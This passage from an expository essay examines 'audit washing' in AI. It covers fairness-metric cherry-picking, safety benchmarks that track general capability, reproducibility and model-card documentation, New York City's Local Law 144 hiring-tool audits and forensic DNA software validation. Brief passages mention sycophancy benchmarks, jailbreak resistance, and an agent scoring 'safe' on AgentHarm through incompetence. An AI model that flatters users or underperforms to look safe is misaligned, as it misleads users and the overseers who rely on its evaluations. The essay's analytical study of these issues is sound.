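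In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) trained a model on a US survey of medical expenditure to predict how much care people would use, then compared its treatment of black and white people on 12 metrics. Four metrics indicated a bias against white people and eight a bias against black people, so someone who reported only one metric could have claimed a bias against either group.

Choosing subgroups afterwards creates a similar problem, which critics can exploit as easily as companies can. Someone who tests a perfectly fair model on 20 independent subgroups, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "bias". The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence when there are more comparisons, but a company could abuse this by adding irrelevant attributes to make a real gap look insignificant. In the medical data, one measure showed a racial gap of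 12.1 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After Meding and Hagendorff corrected for all 134 attributes in the data, the interval included zero.

Developers can also choose which model's score to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, let a few favoured companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

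The main defence is preregistration, which means writing down the metrics, subgroups and pass mark before running the test, preferably somewhere others can check. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that, before anyone decides on deployment, evaluators register the kinds of harm they will look for, how rare a harm they aim to detect, how they will sample, and which results will decide the outcome. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues do not require preregistration, but that researchers generally recommend it even though it can lengthen projects and add stress.

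Preregistration shouldn't stop auditors from investigating unexpected results, which is how OpenAI came to test CLIP with the label "child". Auditors can report such findings as exploratory and test them again on new data before relying on them. A company can still preregister a pass mark that is far too easy, but outsiders can at least see it and object.

### Safety scores that track general capability

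Safetywashing is easy when a safety score rises just because a model has become generally more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how many benchmarks allow this. It collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. It then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, and each model's value on it served as its "capabilities score".

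The researchers then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, and −100% means reversed rankings. The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers called correlations below 40% low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

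| Benchmark | What a safer model does | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (a test for research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
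| Sycophancy | Avoids echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. The correlation depended on the metric as well as the topic. For example, two metrics are used for calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common one, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score combines calibration with a second term that improves as a model becomes more accurate, so a developer could report better "calibration" after improving only accuracy.

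A high correlation undermines a developer's claim to have done something specifically for safety, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark is worthless. A model that knows more may repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits its users. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a summary by adamk, Ren and colleagues, pointed out that newer models may be both more capable and safer because developers did more safety work on them. The correlation may therefore reflect the history of AI development more than the benchmark. Researchers could also change the result by choosing different models. adamk largely agreed, and replied that the correlations were a practical starting point that researchers should keep reassessing. With only 26 models, a correlation of 40% also has a wide 95% interval,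 from about zero to nearly 70%, so the method is much better at telling very high correlations from very low ones than at distinguishing those in between.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests with the same label rank models alike. Safety tests, including those for bias and for refusing harmful requests, often ranked them differently. Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model, predicted agreement between tests better than sharing a concept did. The paper does not conclude that the tests are badly made, because "bias" may cover several things that need not go together. But the disagreement gives developers another way to get a favourable result, by choosing which test to use.

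They also examined BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes. One question describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might wrongly answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ did track reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. This is a problem because companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for new commercial models.

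*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model must decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The headline metric is the F1 score, which combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often it is right when it answers "unsafe". If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2*π*/(1 + *π*). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so this program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. Under balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, the same program would score 0.5, no better than guessing.

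Among the models that Wang and colleagues compared, the small Llama-3.1-8B looked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The score does not depend on whether the agent refused, so a model could presumably do well by being incompetent. The same model came last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. At first, with seven models, the two measures seemed to trade off against each other (a correlation of −0.64), but when they compared 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.02.

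### What a fairness metric leaves out

Better statistics do not satisfy every critic. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that audits often make unjust systems look legitimate. One reason it gives is that auditors have an incentive to choose metrics their clients will pass, which preregistration would partly address. More fundamentally, it objects that a metric describes the algorithm and not the society around it. A hiring tool might treat equally qualified men and women the same and still reproduce the effects of an education system that gave them unequal chances to qualify. Once the tool has passed, managers can cite the audit when anyone complains, and regulators may see no need to look further.

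The post recommends that affected people share in decisions about such systems. It also recommends that they have the right to know about automated decisions, challenge them and get a remedy. An error rate cannot show whether a company respects those rights.

This is a strong argument against concluding from a metric that a system is fair, but a much weaker one against measurement itself. In the health-care case, the harm came from unequal access to care, and researchers exposed it by measuring patients' health as well as their costs. Jacobs and Wallach also count the social consequences of using a measure as part of its validity, so an auditor who takes validity seriously has to look beyond the algorithm. The post itself calls audits incomplete but "not useless", and suggests using metrics as warning thresholds. For example, a developer might have to justify deployment in writing if one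 group's false positive rate is more than 20% higher than other groups' rates. Such a threshold depends on measuring those rates accurately.

A narrow result is therefore useful if the organisation states it narrowly. The worry about legitimacy remains, because some readers will treat even a careful finding as general approval, but the wording can make this less likely. The photo-booth company could have reported that the share of missed smiles differed by three percentage points between age groups in a set of a thousand contractor-labelled faces, and made no claim about all adults.

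## What must be documented so that others can repeat an audit

The photo-booth company's narrower wording would be honest, but customers would still have to trust its three-point gap unless they could check it. Checking can mean rerunning the same analysis on the same data, repeating the test with new data, or judging whether the evidence supports the auditor's verdict. Each check requires different documents, and an organisation can publish a lot without making all three possible.

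### Three ways to check an audit

Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, sorted the many meanings that scientists give to "reproducibility" into methods, results and inferential reproducibility.

| Kind | What the checker does | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Reruns the same analysis on the same data | Test inputs, raw outputs and scores, exclusions, code, prompts, exact model version and settings |
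| Results | Repeats the test with new data | Sampling rule, prompts, grading instructions, access to the model |
| Inferential | Reaches a verdict from the same evidence | Criterion, pass mark and the date someone set it, all results including bad ones |

A rerun mainly checks whether the auditor calculated and reported the result correctly. Even that can be difficult, because the same code can give different results on a differently configured computer, as *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* points out. Language models make it harder, because their outputs are usually partly random and a provider may change or retire a model after the audit. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores providers on how much they disclose about models after release. An auditor can't control such changes, so it is safest to save the model's raw outputs as well as the prompts.

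A successful rerun doesn't show that the audit was right. Anyone who reran the photo-booth company's test would have reproduced its labelling mistakes.

Repeating a test with new data can reveal a lucky result. The National Academies' *Conceptualizing, Measuring, and Studying Reproducibility* (2016) describes how the cancer researcher C. Glenn Begley repeated a published experiment 50 times without getting the published result. The study's lead scientist told Begley that his team had run the experiment six times, got the result once, and published that one because it made the best story. Auditors should therefore report how many times they ran a test. But a different result need not mean the original auditor did anything wrong. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* notes that new data may come from a slightly different population, as it would if the photo booth's customers were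 older this year.

OpenAI's face test shows why an audit also needs to document how its results are judged. OpenAI had set no limit on the rate of non-human labels, so one reader could call the 14% rate for Black faces a failure and another could call it a useful warning without either misreading the evidence.

Researchers often fail to reproduce AI studies. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen, 2026) cites an earlier project that examined 30 highly cited studies and reported a 50% success rate. The investigators didn't attempt eight because the data were private, and they limited each of the others to 40 working hours. Attempts were more likely to succeed when the code was better documented, although 22 attempts are too few to measure this precisely.

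Snelleman and colleagues reviewed 918 AI papers from 2022 to 2024. About 70% came with public code, but 6.7% of the code links were already empty or broken. Dataset audits have the same problem when the data disappear, as when LAION withdrew its collections.

### Datasheets, model cards and dataset analysis

Current practice grew out of two kinds of short document. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from the sheets that electronics makers supply with components. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) also traces model cards to nutrition labels on food.

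Datasheets and model cards help people decide whether a dataset or model suits their purpose, which takes less documentation than letting an outsider repeat a test. A model card, for example, can report an error rate for every group without including the test inputs or the code.

A good datasheet also needs to describe what the dataset contains, which is hard when nobody has labelled the items. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2024) offers a standard way to plan the analysis. The auditor asks who is in the data, what content is in it, and how the two are associated. For example, the paper examines how often captions in LAION-400M that name a sexual identity come with sexual images.

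For each analysis, the auditor records the task, the expected effort, any word lists or classifiers it depends on, the output, and the action taken in response. The auditor also notes whether the analysis measures the data directly or relies on a classifier's predictions, which is especially useful to anyone checking the audit. Díaz and colleagues counted about 80 million male pronouns and just under 50 million female ones in C4, a large collection of web text. Anyone with the same text and word list can repeat that count, whereas a figure for sexual images depends on the classifier that identified them.

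Díaz and colleagues don't describe their own classifiers in detail, so nobody can exactly rerun the parts of their demonstrations that use them. Their text and figure also give different topics as the one that appears most often with "heterosexuality", and readers can't tell which is correct. These problems matter little in what they call "toy demonstrations", but they would matter in an audit. The researchers deliberately set no acceptable thresholds, because these vary with context and over time, so an auditor who uses the framework has to set them.

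### How complete the documents are

In October 2022, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models. Liang and colleagues found model cards for 32,111 of them, or 42.8%, though they report the share as 44.2%. The models with cards accounted for about 90% of downloads, but many of the cards left out information an auditor would want.

| Section of the card | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, top 100 cards |
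|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only 26.9% of the completed evaluation sections discussed results, which is about 4% of all cards. Liang and colleagues searched for sections by keyword, so they may have missed results under other headings. A completed section isn't always a sign of care, since software had apparently generated about 85% of the environmental sections.

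Writing a better model card need not take long. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each, though this didn't include running any new tests.

Newer cards seem to report more. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them. The sample is small and the method differs from Liang and colleagues', so comparing the two figures doesn't reliably show how much reporting has improved.

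For the largest developers, the best evidence comes from Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, and the average was about 41. Companies were much readier to publish results than the means of checking them:

| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
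| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the tests | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 1 |
| Results of tests of its safeguards | 3 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 0 |

Overlap between training and test data matters because a model may remember the answers to questions it trained on. Repeating the test would give the same high score, and only new questions would expose the problem.

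The average score fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but the drop doesn't show that companies became more secretive, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and scored a different set of companies. They do identify some real reversals. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Newer studies report very different average scores depending on what they check. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 model releases on disclosures about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and found an average of 8.9 out of 24, or 37%. *MÖVE* (2026) scored 39 models on documentation questions based on the EU's AI Act and found an average of 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. A developer that advertises a high transparency score should therefore name the checklist used.

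*What Carries Forward?* also found that developers who released only a model's weights averaged 5.2 points, compared with 16.1 for those who released enough to count as open source or reproducible. Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, but they can't determine from the weights alone whether the test questions were in its training data.

### Standards for reporting evaluations

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model has knowledge or skills that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer can satisfy each of its 28 criteria fully, partly or not at all. The developer should state the number of questions, the exact model version, which safeguards were on, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the result. It should also give a sample question and say what evidence would have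 proved its conclusion wrong.

In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues tried to make superficial compliance difficult by asking for specifics. For example, a developer has to describe the question writers' expertise, where a vaguer standard might ask only how it developed the test. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a bad test. It seems reasonable to judge the test's quality separately, provided nobody advertises a high STREAM score as evidence of safety.

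In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so the results show what developers did without it. All three reports failed to meet the same seven of the 23 criteria assessed. They all lacked a sample question, full details of how the testers prompted the model, and conditions that would falsify the conclusion.

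A test's answer format can change how two models compare. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated the answer format, but a reader who didn't know that it mattered could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

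Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 100,000 published results and grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In 96.5% of these, at least one basic setting was missing. The usual omissions were the limit on answer length and the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. None of the benchmarks had a link to a preregistration.

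Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers supplied none of the basic settings, while the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them. Some of the missing settings may exist elsewhere, because the collection relies partly on leaderboards that show little besides scores, but a reader who starts from the leaderboard would still have to find them.

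For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Different settings, chance or a mistake could explain the differences, but it is hard to tell which without knowing the settings.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes that academic papers state the exact model version, the class of models their conclusions cover, and whether any reasoning mode was on. It estimates that this would add about two sentences to a typical paper.

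### The shortest record for a simple claim

Suppose a company claims that "fewer than 1% of outputs are harmful". Nobody can check this, because the company hasn't said which model it tested, which outputs it counted or how it defined "harmful". The fictional record below is close to the shortest that would let an outsider check it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1% of the assistant's replies to users in the week of 5 October were harmful |
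| System | Exact model version, the company's standing instructions to it, temperature, length limit and active safety filters |
| Criterion | A written definition of "harmful" with examples; the claim passes if the upper 95% confidence limit is below 1%; both fixed on 1 September |
| Sample | 2,000 replies drawn at random from all 3 million that week |
| Grading | Two people graded each reply separately and a third settled disagreements; they caught 58 of 60 harmful replies planted as a check |
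| Exclusions | 2 replies that the log had corrupted |
| Result | 10 harmful replies out of 1,998 (0.50%); upper limit 0.85% |
| Files | Prompts, replies, each grader's labels and the code, with directions for getting them |

The result supports the claim because, if the true rate were 1%, a sample of this size would contain ten or fewer harmful replies only about 1% of the time. The smallest sample that could pass is 299 replies, none of them harmful.

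Several of the entries could change the verdict. If both excluded replies were harmful, the upper limit would rise to about 0.97% and the claim would still pass, but with three harmful exclusions it would fail. If the graders had caught only 40 of the 60 planted replies, they would probably have missed about a third of the harmful replies in the sample too, and correcting for that would raise the upper limit to about 1.3%.

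The sampling rule matters even more. If the company's staff had written 2,000 polite questions themselves, the result would reveal little about the replies users get. A random sample of ordinary replies doesn't show how the model responds to people trying to misuse it.

With this record and the files, an outsider could recalculate the limit, regrade the replies, draw a new sample if the company allowed it, and compare the result with a pass mark that the company couldn't have adjusted afterwards. But the files contain people's private conversations, so the company has a good reason not to publish them.

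### Reasons for withholding

Privacy is probably the strongest reason to withhold real users' data. Security is a good reason to withhold some test questions, since a question and model answer about making a pathogen more dangerous could help someone do it. Developers also worry that published questions will end up in the training data of later models, which would spoil the test.

Commercial reasons are harder to assess. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies hide their training data partly because of copyright lawsuits, and hide their spending on computing power because it may give them a competitive advantage. Publishing the results of risk tests could also make a company easier to sue. It is understandable that a company would withhold them for this reason, but the public has good reason to want results that could support a lawsuit.

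IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the 2025 index, which suggests that other companies could disclose most of what they withhold without revealing commercial secrets. IBM may have had less to protect, though. It estimated that the model cost about $10 million to build, far less than the largest developers spend.

### Partial answers to the conflict

A sealed test set can reduce the risk of leaks. An independent body keeps the questions secret, runs the test and publishes the score. It can also publish a hash of the question file in advance, so anyone who later sees the file can confirm that it hasn't changed. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing at least one example, which would give away little.

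Outsiders still can't check whether the other questions resemble the example, or whether the answer key is correct. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, for instance, included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether it required planning or only the recall of facts. The questions may also not stay secret. If the testers reach the model through the developer's own service, the questions pass through the developer's computers, and the public has to trust the developer not to keep them.

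Controlled access would suit the users' conversations better. Approved researchers could regrade the replies on a secure computer and take away only the totals. Everyone else would have to trust that the researchers saw the complete files. If the company decides who gets access, it can turn down its critics, and readers may never learn who applied.

Developers can show sensitive details to an auditor without making them public. Under STREAM, a developer can leave such details out without losing marks if an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, attests to them. Brundage and colleagues write that what the public learns from outside assessments currently depends on the agreement between the auditor and the company. They want standard reports in which the company must justify each redaction.

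The public can't reach its own verdict from an attestation. Readers can't tell whether the auditor examined the details closely or whether another expert would have drawn the same conclusion from them. Gray had this difficulty with the privacy assessments of Google and Facebook because parts were redacted, and some developers' risk reports now contain redactions too.

A company that has to withhold one item can still publish the rest. In the invented example, it could withhold the conversations and release everything else, including the graders' labels for all 1,998 replies. An outsider could confirm the upper limit of 0.85%, but would have to trust the company that the 1,988 replies labelled harmless were harmless.

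## Audits that follow the rules and still mislead

Audit washing should be harder when a law, rather than the company, sets who carries out an audit, what they calculate and whether anyone else sees the result. In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. So far, even audits that follow the city's rules often reveal little about whether a tool treats applicants fairly.

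### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The city can fine an employer between $500 and $1,500 a day for each violation.

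Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit.

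The auditor must have no financial stake in the tool or the employer, apart from the fee. Since the employer or the software vendor usually pays that fee, most of these audits are second-party audits. The law does not require auditors to hold a licence or qualification. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) reports interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, who disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with, and some sold the same clients advice on reducing bias. Others thought an independent auditor should never give advice.

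The interviews also revealed that some employers had used their own staff for early audits, arguing that another department was independent enough. The city's final rules seem to forbid this, because they exclude anyone who works for the employer or the vendor.

### The impact ratio and its missing pass mark

When a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who were selected) and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 150 of 1,000 women (15%), the impact ratio for women is 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75.

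An impact ratio of 0.75 is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but New York City's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can publish the ratio, as the law requires, and keep using the hiring tool unchanged. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, so a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. But federal agencies are less likely to act on it than they were when the city wrote its rules, because the president ordered them in April 2025 to give low priority to cases of unintentional discrimination.

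How much a ratio shows also depends on the number of applicants. If the tool had selected 20 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the 95% confidence interval for the five-point gap would run from about −5.5 to 15.5 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 1,000 of each and the same selection rates, the interval would be roughly 1.7 to 8.3 points, which excludes zero.

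### How pooling can hide discrimination

Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. There is a good reason to allow this, since a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful test. But employers use tools differently, and combining their data can cancel out opposite disparities, as in this invented example:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
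|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 0.50 for women |
| Employer B | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 0.50 for men |
| Both together | 450 of 2,000 (22.5%) | 450 of 2,000 (22.5%) | 1.00 for both |

Both employers could publish a perfect ratio of 1.00 even though each selects one sex at half the rate of the other. A woman thinking of applying to employer A would learn nothing useful from that ratio.

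Real audits seldom include enough detail for a reader to detect this. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. They often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools appeared to share results from the same analyses. Pooling is a plausible explanation, and the rules would allow it, but readers could not confirm it from the reports.

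### Why the median can hide bias

Many tools give each candidate a score and let the employer choose the passing score. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The impact ratio compares these rates between groups. This amounts to assuming that every employer advances the top half of its candidates.

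Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, show how an audit that compares the share of each group scoring above the median can miss a disparity in who gets selected. They worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits, but anyone can check the mathematics. Suppose two groups of equal size both have normally distributed scores with an average of 50. The standard deviation is 8 for group A and 12 for group B, so group B has more very high and very low scores. Half of each group scores above the median, which gives a perfect impact ratio of 1.0. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 60, it selects about 20.2% of group B and 10.6% of group A, which gives group A an impact ratio of 0.52.

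Filippi and colleagues also looked for the problem in real data on 77,460 candidates. A recruitment company had trained ten scoring models and treated 50 out of 100 as the passing score. The researchers compared impact ratios at the median with those at this real cut-off, separately for gender and ethnicity, for a total of 20 comparisons. In four of these, the two methods disagreed about whether there was a violation of the four-fifths rule for some group. Using the median missed a violation in three cases and wrongly indicated one in the fourth. With one model, for example, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the real cut-off.

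The two methods usually agreed, at least for this company, whose cut-off was in the middle of the scale, but they could differ much more for an employer that interviews only the top 5% of applicants. The city first proposed comparing average scores, which would have been worse because the averages understated the bias in all four cases. Filippi and colleagues suggest combining the impact ratios at every possible cut-off, but accept that using the employer's real cut-off is better when the auditor knows it. Using the real cut-off seems the obvious remedy, though auditors could not apply it to pooled data from employers with different cut-offs.

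### What auditors had to work with

Even a well-chosen ratio depends on good data, and employers often lacked it. Groves and colleagues interviewed an auditor whose client had no information on gender, so the client assumed that its applicants were half men and half women, like the US population. Some auditors guessed people's race or gender from their names, although the rules prohibit this. Others struggled to get data from vendors, who have no duty under the law to help.

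Another auditor said the city gave so little guidance on choosing data that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor denied ever doing this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company Eticas developed software to automate these audits, also list unreliable data among the main problems they met.

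Several interviewees did see a benefit in the law, saying it had led clients to start thinking about responsible AI more broadly. One compared it to the first pancake, which is usually bad but makes the later ones better. Auditors earn money from this wider work, so they may be inclined to see it favourably.

### How few employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job applicant's position. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

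The other 380 didn't necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided the law didn't cover its tool, or might notify candidates by email. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether there should have been one.

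The ratios that employers published look good. Only nine of 386, or about 2%, were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer took down a report that contained two low ratios. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but their evidence fits that explanation.

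Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit result. At the maximum daily rate, a year's fine for one violation comes to $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. For some employers, the law has therefore made publishing a bad result more expensive than withholding it. Removing the duty to publish would solve that problem but sacrifice the law's main benefit. A better answer might be to raise the fines or offer some legal protection to employers that publish a bad result and fix the tool.

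### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues had a larger collection, with 44 reports covering 116 audits by 11 known auditors. They found that 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier 2% is a share of individual ratios, so the two figures can be consistent. A full audit has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and fourteen for the combinations. If each had a 2.3% chance of being low, independently of the others, about four audits in ten would include at least one low ratio. The different samples could easily explain the rest of the gap.

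A low ratio in one small group may be a fluke, and the rules allow auditors to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Leaving them out is statistically reasonable, but it mostly removes Indigenous applicants. Someone in one of these groups may find no result for it in any employer's report.

Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several they did not know it for most of them. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9, and there are another 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women, the ratio would be 0.6 if the tool had rejected them all (45 ÷ 150, or 30%, against 50% for men) and about 1.27 if it had selected them all.

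Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits wherever the audits gave enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these people resembled the other applicants demographically, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures are shares of ratios that could be below 0.8, so neither is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

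The law also permits "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. Some auditors generated candidates' scores with a random-number generator. These scores have no connection to the tool, so any ratio calculated from them is meaningless.

### When a legal audit becomes audit washing

Publishing a table of ratios becomes audit washing when someone claims more than the table supports. An employer that only posts the table is probably not audit washing, even if the audit is weak. One vendor, however, wrote that its audit had ensured that "our candidate screening features are not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit did not report how many applicants were in each group. A fuller private version might justify more confidence in the ratios, but comparing applicants by race and sex could not rule out bias against older or disabled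 applicants.

Some auditors also overstated their results. One auditor's dashboard coloured every item green for "clear", although the audit used only test data. Another said tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

The law may also encourage people to assume too much, because it calls a narrow set of calculations a "bias audit". When it took effect, some news outlets wrongly reported that companies would have to prove their software was not sexist or racist.

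Still, Wright, Gerchick and their colleagues could do their studies only because the law made employers publish audit results. Few employers had released such figures before, and outsiders could not have noticed the random scores or duplicated results in a private report. This is a good argument for keeping mandatory publication and fixing the rest of the law.

### Weak enforcement and the changes in 2026

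The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This is a poor way to enforce it, because applicants seldom know whether an employer uses a tool that needs an audit.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. It called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one. Some of the 17 might turn out to be lawful, but the size of the gap suggests that the city did not check carefully.

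The department promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI carries out bias audits under the law, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. Better enforcement should produce more audits but would not by itself make them more informative.

The law was still in effect in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) included it in a briefing for employers. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees, which could lead to further reform. The Illinois Human Rights Act takes a more direct approach. Since 1 January 2026, it has prohibited employers from using AI in a discriminatory way and required them to give notice when they use it. A discriminatory outcome is therefore illegal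 whether or not anybody has audited the tool.

### DNA software that met the standard's wording

New York's law gives auditors no detailed standard for their work. A study of forensic software suggests that whether a professional standard would help depends heavily on its wording.

Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret DNA samples that are hard to read, often because they contain DNA from several people. An analyst enters the sample, a suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed to it. The software returns a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed with its probability if the suspect did not. A jury may then hear that number. STRmix, one of the two leading programs, has been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide, according to its makers.

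Before a US laboratory uses such software on real cases, it must test how well the software works in that laboratory. This is a form of self-audit. In 2020 a standards body set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these tests. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared the standard with five audit reports by four laboratories on versions of STRmix. They listed everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do, took the most lenient reading where the wording was unclear, and concluded that all five reports could count as compliant. They also found that the reports fell short of the standard's aims at every stage.

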